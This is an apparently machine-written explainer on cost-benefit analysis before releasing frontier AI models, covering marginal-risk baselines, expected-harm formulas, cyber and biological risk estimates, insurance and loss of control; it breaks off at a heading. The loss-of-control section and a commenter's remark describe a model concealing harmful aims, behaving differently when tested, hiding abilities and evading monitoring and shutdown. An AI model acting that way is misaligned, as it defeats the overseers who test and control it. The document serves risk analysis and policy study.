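# Cost-benefit analysis of frontier AI models before release

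## What is compared: release options, marginal effects and the baseline

A cost-benefit analysis of a frontier AI model before release estimates the good and the harm that would follow if people outside the company could use the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability available at the time, built by companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Release can mean giving access to a few chosen customers, offering a public service such as a chatbot, or publishing files that anyone can download and run. The analysis is needed because good and harm often come from the same ability. A model capable enough in biology to speed up drug discovery may also make biological weapons easier to produce, and a developer cannot easily release the first ability without the second.

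Public bodies have weighed costs against benefits in this way for decades in decisions about dams, medicines and road safety. The practice is new for AI releases, and developers' safety policies still deal almost entirely with harm.

An expected value is the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million. Net benefit is benefits minus costs, so a project with that expected cost and $60 million in benefits has a net benefit of $50 million. The value of a statistical life expresses small changes in many people's risk of death in money. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure is not the price of any particular person's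 life, but it lets an analyst include deaths from a possible attack and dollars from higher productivity in the same sum.

### The options

A developer, or a government with power over the developer, has at least six options when deciding whether to release a model.

| Option | Who gets the model | What the developer can still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Anyone, through an app or an API (the channel by which other software sends requests to a hosted model) | Safeguards, terms of access, the model itself; the developer can also withdraw it |
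| Release with stronger safeguards | Anyone, but with stricter refusals, filters, monitoring or checks on users | The same, in either direction |
| Restricted release | Selected users, for a time or permanently | The list of users |
| Delay | Nobody until a set date or until some condition holds | Everything |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Nothing about the copies already in circulation |
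| No release | Nobody outside the company | The decision itself |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides the options more finely into seven levels of access, from a model that outsiders cannot access to one whose weights, data and code are all free to use. Options can also follow one another. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares immediate public release with giving a model to people who defend computer networks some weeks before everyone else.

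Releasing open weights differs from the other options because it cannot be reversed. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy still has it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) represents the effect of a release option on harm as an exposure scalar, a single number that multiplies the harm a model would enable. The scalar is 1 for access through a public API and less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because people can copy the files, retrain them, remove the safeguards and build them into automated tools. As a made-up example, if a model would enable $100 million of expected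 harm through a public API, a scalar of 0.2 would reduce that to $20 million for a restricted release, and a scalar of 1.5 would raise it to $150 million for open weights. Anterola and colleagues also treat their own values as placeholders, and they rate the effect of release conditions as the part of their model with the weakest evidence. The scalar adjusts only the harm. Restricting release to 200 vetted laboratories also reduces the model's benefits, so an analyst has to scale both sides before comparing them.

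### The core formula

For any option *o*, write *B(o)* and *H(o)* for the expected benefit and harm in a world where the developer takes that option, and *B₀* and *H₀* for the expected benefit and harm in the baseline, the world without this release. The net benefit is

$$NB(o) = [B(o) - H(o)] - [B_0 - H_0]$$

Rearranged, that is the marginal benefit, *B(o) − B₀*, minus the marginal harm, *H(o) − H₀*.

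Suppose that fraudsters using existing tools cause $500 million of losses a year, and that honest users gain $200 million a year from existing AI models. General release of a new model would raise the losses to $530 million and the gains to $260 million. It would therefore add $60 million of gains and $30 million of losses, for a net benefit of $30 million. A restricted release would raise losses only to $503 million and gains only to $225 million, for a net benefit of $22 million. Both options are better than no release, and general release is better than restricted release by $8 million. An analyst who ignored the baseline would compare gains of $260 million with losses of $530 million and reject the model because of fraud that would have happened anyway.

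Subtracting the same baseline from every option doesn't change their order. The baseline sets the zero point, above which releasing is better than not releasing. It also determines the size of the marginal effects. If a competitor is about to publish an equally good model, losses will rise to about $530 million and gains to about $260 million whatever this developer does, so the marginal losses and gains from its own release shrink towards zero.

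### Marginal risk

The idea of counting only the added harm took hold in the AI debate through an argument about open weights. In October 2023, MIT researchers published a study of what open language models could tell someone who wanted to make a pandemic pathogen, and urged policymakers to keep such weights from spreading. They did not compare the models' answers with what the same person could find on the web. Studies from RAND and OpenAI then made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with the internet alone.

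Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the missing comparison into a general method. Marginal risk, in their usage, is the extra risk that society bears because of open models, over and above the risk from older technology, closed models or some other reference point. Their framework has six steps, which they work through for the automated search for flaws in software:

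1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with which resources. Here a lone hacker, a small group or a state-backed team uses a model to find flaws it can exploit.
2. Describe the existing risk, without open models. Attackers have had automated tools for years, among them fuzzers, which throw malformed input at a program until something breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, run the same search tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
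4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search successfully with an open model.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against whatever is new. Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, so that people who disagree can see where they part.

Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk in that case, but when they applied the same six steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open image models let a user build a version tuned to one person, which people with no skill can then use. Platforms can take down known images, but this does little to stop people from making new ones, and there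 were already many victims.

Such verdicts quickly become outdated. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues could draw on tests in which AI agents attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and they treated the results as the best public proxy for real attacking ability. Kapoor and colleagues had warned in a post about their paper that a small marginal risk today does not rule out a larger one later. The six steps also cover only harms. The paper discusses the benefits of openness at length, but only qualitatively, and never compares them with the harms on a common scale.

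The baseline can be hypothetical rather than the present state of the world. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with release of the same model through an API, for example, but add that the analyst must then examine how well the API's safeguards work instead of assuming that a closed model is safe. The choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, leave loss of control over AI systems out of their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than proprietary release would. That reason would not apply if the baseline were no release at all.

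The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure for open models. Risk modellers have since built this measure into their procedure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world where nobody uses language models, drawing on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then adds the models' contribution. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) follows the same order for attacks ranging from phishing to espionage. This approach suits crimes that already have a history, but there is no past frequency to use as a baseline for an AI system escaping its developer's control.

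### Why the baseline is hard to fix

There are several ways to define what would happen without a release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four baselines that developers might use: human performance on the task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues, 2024) points out that if developers include the models they expect from rivals in the baseline, each company can justify behaving recklessly on the ground that the others are about to do the same.

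Those expectations are often reasonable, all the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a rival's equal model would have arrived in nine months anyway, what a release adds is nine months of earlier access. The size of that head start differs between groups of people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models it with a separate rate λ at which each group finds a substitute for a withheld model, by theft, by copying or from a foreign developer. The expected capability that release adds for a group at time *t* is then

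$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. With Commey's assumed rates, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43. One year on, release has added 39% of the model's full value to those attackers and 50% to the defenders. For opportunists, who have no other route, it has added nearly all of it. The rates are assumptions, but the lesson about baselines does not depend on them: one date for "when rivals catch up" is too coarse.

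A new model can cause marginal harm even when a rival's riskier model is already on the market. Williams and colleagues argue that misuse would add no harm only if malicious users knew about the riskier model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. The added harm is clearer with accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to that advice. To estimate marginal harm, the developer also needs to know how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, and much of that information is private.

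Even with perfect information, a baseline that includes everything already on the market is a problem because each release moves it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes the result as a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small marginal risks accumulate until somebody unknowingly releases an unacceptably dangerous model. If the annual chance of some catastrophic attack is 1%, and a rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the current risk, 24 releases at the limit raise the annual chance to 3.4%. If the rule instead allows each release to add up to a tenth of the current risk, the first release can still add only 0.1 points, but 24 releases at the limit raise the chance to about 9.8%. A fixed baseline with a total allowance of 0.5 points above the original 1% would have blocked the sixth release in the first case and the fifth in the second.

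*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth and rejects comparison with a developer's previous open-weight model as "a slippery slope". Koessler and colleagues make a related argument that the increase in risk should be expressed in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

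If developers release models one after another and each release really adds more good than harm, measured against the world just before it, the releases together also do more good than harm. The subtraction itself is therefore sound. Marginal estimates mislead when a developer treats a small harm as no harm, when errors in the estimates all lean the same way, or when society cannot tolerate the total harm whatever the benefits. They also mislead when each of several developers is enough to cause the harm alone. A comment under *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of three developers with independent chances of 80% each. If 80% is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance is 99.2% with all three and 96% if any one of them is removed. Each can truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points. Williams and colleagues borrow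 a similar case from the law. A worker spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause the cancer, and every mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts still hold all the owners liable.

A fixed baseline avoids this creep. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives the example of a "pre-AI" baseline that includes only technology available in 2023. However, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of large developers, observes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* that a fixed standard could handicap a company whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Malicious users would then turn to the rivals' models. The threat from other sources also changes over time, so a 2023 baseline gradually becomes outdated.

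Developers have mixed fixed and moving baselines. In mid-2025 Anthropic compared a model's risk before safeguards with a fixed baseline from 2023, but reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger level without equivalent ones. OpenAI reserved a similar right in April 2025, provided that it confirmed the competitor's lapse, announced the change, stayed more protective than the competitor and found that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Among thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, Williams and colleagues counted at least six developers whose policies referred to competitors' models in some such way. They find this odd by the standards of other industries. European transport regulators also use a moving baseline, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art,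 so standards rise as technology improves, whereas a baseline set by the least careful competitor lowers them.

An analyst can calculate both baselines, which answer different questions. For a decision about one model, the right comparison is the world as it would be without the release, because the release is all the decision changes. Comparison with a fixed year shows how much risk has built up across all developers, which someone also needs to monitor. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treats this monitoring as a precondition for marginal comparisons, which are safe to use only once a company or regulator has a stable limit on tolerable risk. A published estimate should at least state its baseline, which developers have done inconsistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts developers with mature safety-critical industries, which mostly judge their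 systems against a stable baseline.

### Capability thresholds and analyses of regulations

Most large developers already have a procedure for deciding about dangerous models, but it is not a cost-benefit analysis. They set capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before special measures apply. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber operations, for example, covers a model that can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. A model that reaches this threshold needs stronger safeguards. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until its safeguards meet a specified standard.

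Benefits mostly play no part in decisions based on capability thresholds. A model that could transform medical research faces the same threshold as one that is merely good at office work. Meta and Google DeepMind are partial exceptions. Meta considers benefits when it decides how to release a model that falls below its critical threshold, and Google DeepMind allows for lower security if it judges that the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to weigh benefits against risks as an open question, and thinks the answer needs public discussion as well as a company's judgment. Thresholds are popular because a developer can test a model against a description of a capability without estimating the value of its benefits or harms.

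Governments have sometimes weighed marginal risks against marginal benefits for a whole class of models at once. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, considered whether open weights in general bring more marginal risk than marginal benefit. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* concludes that models were changing too fast to tell. A single release is a narrower subject because it involves one model, whose abilities people can test, and a short list of options.

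In American policy, "cost-benefit analysis" also refers to the analysis that federal agencies must produce for large regulations before they take effect, which a White House office reviews. An analysis of an AI regulation reverses the signs used in an analysis of a release. Suppose a rule would delay a model by three months, and society would lose $15 million of benefits and avoid $7 million of harm during the delay. The agency counts the lost $15 million as a cost of regulating and the avoided $7 million as a benefit, for a net benefit of −$8 million. A developer comparing release now with a three-month delay counts the $15 million as a benefit of release and the $7 million as a harm, for a net benefit of +$8 million. The signs differ because the agency's baseline is a world without the rule, where the model is released, while the developer's baseline is a world without the immediate release.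 The agency would also have to add what companies spend on compliance and what the government spends on enforcement. Its analysis is also broader because a rule covers many models over many years, including some that nobody has built yet.

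## Estimating the harm a release would add

To estimate marginal harm, an analyst starts with a threat pathway, the chain of steps that leads from a model's availability to an actual harm. The analyst then estimates the probability of each step, how many people might attempt the pathway, and how much harm would result if one of them succeeded. The method comes from nuclear engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke reactor accidents into smaller failures, estimated the chance of each and combined the estimates. Engineers can usually list in advance the ways a reactor might fail, but this is much harder for a general-purpose AI model. The people attempting a threat pathway also change their plans as circumstances change.

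### The formula

For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

$$H = N \times A \times P \times D$$

where *N* is the number of people or groups who try, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the average damage when one does. The analyst calculates this twice: *H₀* for attackers with the tools they would have anyway, and *H₁* for attackers with unrestricted use of the new model. Suppose safeguards deny the model's help to a share *s* of the attackers, who then fall back on their old tools. If all attackers are alike, the release adds

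$$\Delta H = (1 - s)(H_1 - H_0)$$

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the AI safety organisation SaferAI and outside experts, contains a fully worked baseline for one crime: ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and lock a firm's data and demand payment. The inputs came from police figures, security firms' reports and a good deal of guesswork:

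- **Groups.** The researchers started from about 700 criminal partners of ransomware services and assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about ten people. They then multiplied by the shares that attack companies of this size, that both steal and lock data, and that break in through a software flaw. About 10 gangs remained.
- **Attempts.** A gang of ten has enough working time for about 150 attacks a year. Known successes pointed to 350, and the payouts a gang needs to stay together pointed to 400. The researchers chose 200.
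- **Success.** An attack has to get through nine uncertain steps, with chances between 50% and 90% each. Multiplied together, they give 6.4%.
- **Damage.** Recovery costs a victim about $650,000. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000. The total is roughly $0.8 million.

The expected harm is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

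Now suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would raise the number of gangs to 12, attempts per gang to 220, the chance of success to 8% and the damage per success to $0.85 million. Expected harm would rise to about $180 million a year. No single input would rise by more than 25%, but the total would rise by 75% because the increases multiply. The release would add about $77 million a year without safeguards, and about $23 million with safeguards that stop 70% of the misuse.

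That last step is easy to get wrong because skilled attackers are more likely than casual ones to defeat safeguards, and they also do more damage. If safeguards stop 70% of attackers, but the remaining 30% would have caused 80% of the added harm, the release still adds $62 million in harm. SaferAI's researchers left out the safeguards term, in effect setting *s* to zero, because reports from 2025 showed that determined users could still get around the protections on leading models.

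### Which inputs tests can supply

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, sort the evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgement. The five terms of the formula differ greatly in how much they depend on each type.

| Term | Evidence | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Number who try (*N*) | Arrests, court cases, leaked criminal records | How many more would try if a model made it easier |
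| Attempts each (*A*) | Reported attacks, estimates of working time | Failed attempts, which attackers rarely publicise |
| Chance of success (*P*) | Capability tests, uplift studies, past attacks | How success on a test carries over to a real target |
| Damage (*D*) | Company surveys, insurance claims, past disasters | Events larger than any on record |
| Share stopped (*s*) | Testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards | How hard real attackers would try, and what they would use instead |

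Tests of the model itself mainly help estimate *P* and *s*. Even for these, Jackson and colleagues regard benchmark scores as evidence that a capability exists, not as a measure of how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Testing a model also can't reveal how many people want to cause a pandemic. After months of testing, a developer may therefore know one factor fairly well but still have little idea of the product of all the factors.

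Experts can fill gaps in the data with their own estimates, but they struggle to make informed ones without incidents or test results to work from. Historical records are also becoming less useful as a baseline. Criminals now use AI in ways that leave few traces, so it is getting harder to tell how well they would do without it.

### Quantitative models of cyberattacks

SaferAI's ransomware model is one of nine. The others cover attackers ranging from amateurs who redirect invoices to a state agency that steals weapons designs. All nine break an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and express the harm in dollars.

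To account for AI, the researchers linked each uncertain input to a score on one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had offered rewards for finding. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated the inputs of the ransomware model for AI systems that could solve progressively harder tasks. Each expert gave 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, discussed them with the others and revised them. Since this takes weeks or months, the researchers had a language model play five different experts for the other eight scenarios, and for the ransomware scenario as a check.

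A computer then drew a value for each input at random from the estimated range, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. With the simulated experts' estimates, the annual harm from the ransomware scenario came out as follows:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
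| A system that solves the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The upper end of the first range is about 200 times the lower end, even though the range is for a common crime with years of records. The most likely value in the table is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but that does not mean AI adds no harm. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the most likely value is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

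For a release decision, an analyst would run the calculation twice, once with the score of the best model already available and once with the new model's score. If those scores matched the two rows, the most likely value would rise by $93 million. But the cost-benefit formula requires the difference between the averages, which in distributions like these depend heavily on the rare, expensive outcomes.

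The risk estimate also depends heavily on who supplies the inputs. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, were sometimes up to 70% lower. When the inputs were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with each other mostly about quantities. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

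October 2025 systems raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most for phishing. The expected harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that unreliable tools might hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible. But they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which excluded the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average. Part of the apparent fall is therefore an artefact of how a language model expresses uncertainty. SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and recommend using the estimates for comparisons, such as finding which step of an attack defenders should make harder.

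Only one check against real data was possible. Scaled up to all ransomware gangs, the baseline implies about $600 million in ransom payments a year, and the analytics firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. This gives the baseline some support but doesn't measure the added effect of AI.

### Errors in the structure

Better inputs would not fix every problem with these models. Most risk models treat their inputs as independent, according to Jackson and colleagues, but an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at the others too. Assuming independence can change the estimate a lot. If an attack has five independent steps that each succeed half the time, it works 3% of the time. If half the attackers succeed at each step 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the average for each step is still 50%, but attacks work 16% of the time.

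SaferAI accounted for some of the dependence between inputs by asking for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. Modelling the dependence between every pair is impractical, since ten inputs have 45 pairs. Bayesian networks, which diagram how variables influence one another and attach a probability to each link, can represent the dependencies, but they need more estimates from experts who already have little evidence.

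SaferAI's models also hold companies' defences fixed while attackers improve with AI, on the assumption that criminals adopt new tools faster. This overstates the harm if the same release helps companies find and repair security flaws. An analyst who counts those repairs as a benefit would count them twice by also subtracting them from the harm.

Incomplete coverage, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. Nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe therefore suggested treating many current risk models as lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can count against a release if the harm from the listed scenarios alone exceeds the benefits. If the benefits are larger, the release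 may still not be worthwhile, because the missing scenarios could add enough harm to reverse the result.

### Biological weapons

There is even less to put into the formula for biological weapons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sketches a pathway in which a biological design tool is deployed, a malicious person uses it, and a pandemic follows. It treats AI as making steps on existing routes easier, since nobody had credibly shown a model proposing a new route. Measures early in the pathway can reduce what the tool can do, and later ones can make an outbreak less likely to spread.

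Anterola and colleagues write the biological risk as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that one succeeds, times the expected casualties. They develop only the chance of success and give no values for the other two terms. Some stages of their pathway require knowledge, which a language model might help with, and others are physical. If a would-be attacker has a 10% chance of getting through the knowledge stages and a 5% chance of getting through the physical ones, the overall chance is 0.5%. A perfect adviser could raise that at most tenfold, to 5%. Anterola and colleagues add that laboratory automation could turn some physical obstacles into problems of knowledge, which would remove that limit.

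Other analysts avoid numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates the effect of AI on catastrophic terrorism in the graded phrases of British intelligence assessments, such as "realistic possibility". It also warns that its ratings may be too low, because a RAND study from December 2025 found that current models can guide users through technical parts of weapons development. Such phrases avoid implying more precision than the evidence supports, but an analyst cannot subtract them from a benefit in dollars.

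Numerical estimates of harm span wide ranges even before AI is considered. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that accidental laboratory releases could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. If every such pandemic killed 80 million, the expected toll would be about 6,000 to 143,000 deaths a year. Other researchers have strongly contested the study's assumptions.

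### Greenblatt's estimate for open weights

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated the harm from open-weight models in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. He estimated that if models with that ability were available as open weights, they would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. His baseline is a world in which no such model has open weights and closed models have strong safeguards. The estimate therefore covers open release at this level of capability in general, and a second, equally capable open model would add much less harm.

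Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1%. These two figures do not produce the headline by themselves:

$$0.001 \times 30{,}000{,}000 = 30{,}000$$

To reach 100,000 deaths with pandemics of that size, the yearly chance would have to rise by 0.33 percentage points. A smaller rise would be enough if the average pandemic were worse. For example, if nine in ten killed 30 million people and one in ten killed 730 million, the average would be 100 million, and the chance would have to rise by only 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.15 percentage points with an average of 67 million deaths would also work. Greenblatt does not say which combination he has in mind, but he says pandemic deaths have a heavy tail,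 meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the average. He adds that one widely reported attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do.

The post does not break the probability down into the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of success. Greenblatt says the probability depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are, and that he understands his estimate to be similar to those of relevant experts. It would take many years of experience to correct the estimate. If the true increase were 0.33% a year, there would still be a 97% chance of ten years without a pandemic caused this way.

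Greenblatt values each life lost at $1 million to $10 million, a range he considers reasonable once it includes the wider economic damage of a pandemic. This puts the harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He estimates that open weights would have to raise GDP by around 0.1% to 1%, compared with a closed release of the same model, for the ordinary benefits to match that harm, and he doubts that they would. He guesses that removing dangerous virology data from training might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and thinks that much better screening of synthetic DNA orders could eliminate most of it at this level of capability.

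Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the harms, because open weights could make an AI takeover less likely. He puts the chance that AI systems far more powerful than today's will take over at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed by that and other AI risks at perhaps 20%. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies retrain models and study their inner workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

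He doesn't estimate how much the risk would fall, but his other figures imply that a tiny reduction would be enough. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Reducing that by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, which would offset the deaths from a year of open release. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and an increase of the same size would double the expected deaths from release. Greenblatt mentions one way release could increase the risk, which is that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable. He declines to campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but he thinks people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them. His view would change if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, or once models could greatly speed up AI research or survive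 and copy themselves without human help.

Commenters disputed several inputs. One noted that terrorists have many cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them, which suggests that very few people are trying to kill as many as possible. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts are enough to support the low probabilities he had given. Another commenter thought 0.1% was too low and asked where it came from.

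A more damaging objection concerned the supposed gains for safety research. A commenter looked for safety research using DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the largest open models at the time, and found little. Researchers mostly used much smaller models, which become dangerous later than the largest ones and are easier to train without biological data. If that is right, safety research can get most of the benefit without the release of the most capable models. The reply was that researchers did use a model with 70 billion parameters and would probably move on to somewhat larger ones.

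Others thought open weights might make the larger risks worse. A state such as North Korea could adapt a model it could not have built, and a wave of bioterrorism might leave societies less able to make good decisions about AI. A dangerous model might also hide its abilities during testing and then spread beyond anyone's control once its weights were public. One newcomer to the subject doubted the whole argument because companies that sell closed models clearly benefit if people conclude that open ones are deadly.

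### How insurers price attacks that have not happened

Insurers face a similar shortage of data. They can price fire cover from the frequency of past fires and the average claim, but large terrorist attacks are too rare and varied for that. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States partly solved the problem by sharing the losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the arrangement, which began in 2002. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack, each insurer pays claims up to a deductible, set as a percentage of its premiums, and a share of the claims beyond that. When losses are extreme, the federal government pays most of the rest, and it may have to recover the money through surcharges on later premiums. Insurers can then set a price without knowing exactly how bad the worst case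 is.

The Treasury also collects estimates of losses from attacks that have never occurred. Each year it writes a detailed scenario and requires all but the smallest relevant insurers to calculate what they would have to pay. The 2026 scenario combines the destruction of several data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider, and specifies the exact location and how long the cloud service takes to recover. More than 90% of the insurers respond, using their own policies to estimate losses for property, business interruption, disability and other categories. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. The whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

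Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run the same exercise for AI disasters. They argue that insurers already know how to estimate the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic, whether or not AI was involved. They add that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001. They expect even rough estimates to be useful, because people who work through a disaster in detail notice ways to prevent it. They acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be global or set off further catastrophes, and that the current exercise covers only a narrow set of questions about one local event.

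For a release decision, the exercise would supply only *D*, the damage if an attack succeeds. Expected cost also depends on probability, so a $240 billion loss has an expected cost of $240 million a year if its annual probability is 1 in 1,000, and $2.4 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Insurers' estimates would also leave out losses they don't insure, including most of the value of lives lost. But model tests cannot supply *D*, and every developer could use the same estimate.

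Other proposals try to price the whole risk. Trout (2024) suggested compulsory disaster insurance for developers of the largest models, with a fee for each training run and a government agency to estimate the harm of different disasters. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors receive extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so extra interest of 3% a year suggests that they put the annual chance at no more than about 3%. Developers with worse scores on a standard safety index would pay more, but whoever built the index would have to rely on the same uncertain evidence about threats and safeguards. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that data on the frequency and size of AI losses are missing, and that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to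 mature.

### Loss of control

A model might also cause harm without a malicious user, by acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it in a way they cannot stop. The same kind of formula can cover this risk, with the chance of success replaced by the product of four chances: that the model has a tendency to pursue harmful aims, that it acts on them when it has an opportunity, that monitoring misses this, and that nobody can shut it down in time. Part of the risk exists without a release, because the developer already runs the model on its own computers. A release adds copies that are connected to more tools and supervised by people who know less about the model. With open weights, it also adds copies that the developer cannot switch off.

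Each of these inputs is less well supported than its counterpart in the ransomware model. The analyst has no historical rate to start from and, as Jackson and colleagues note, no agreed list of steps like the one MITRE provides for cyberattacks. Test results are also less reliable, since a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If reasonable estimates of each of the four probabilities range from 1% to 50%, their product could range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 16.

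The four chances are also closely linked. A model that has harmful aims and conceals them well is more likely both to pass its tests and to escape monitoring. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a harmful tendency is likely to be present in all of them or in none, whereas a thousand criminals make separate choices, and their successes and failures partly average out over a year. An expected value for loss of control therefore mostly reflects how confident the analyst is about one unknown fact, whether the model has such a tendency.

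War games can show some of how harm might unfold. RAND has run exercises on loss of control and concluded that governments "lack a common framework to analyse and respond" to it. Carpenter and colleagues note that such exercises do not produce systematic estimates of losses. The exercises also do not produce the probabilities this formula needs. According to Jackson and colleagues, one of SaferAI's companion papers recommends firm guarantees, rather than expected values, for events that society considers unacceptable under any circumstances, and probabilities for everything else.

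## What tests of dangerous capabilities can and cannot show

Tests can help estimate *P*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *s*, the share of attackers whom safeguards stop, but the tests that come closest to real harm are the slowest. A developer can test a new model on a set of exam questions within a day. The largest laboratory trial so far took more than a year to prepare and run, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way.

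### Benchmarks and expert red-teaming

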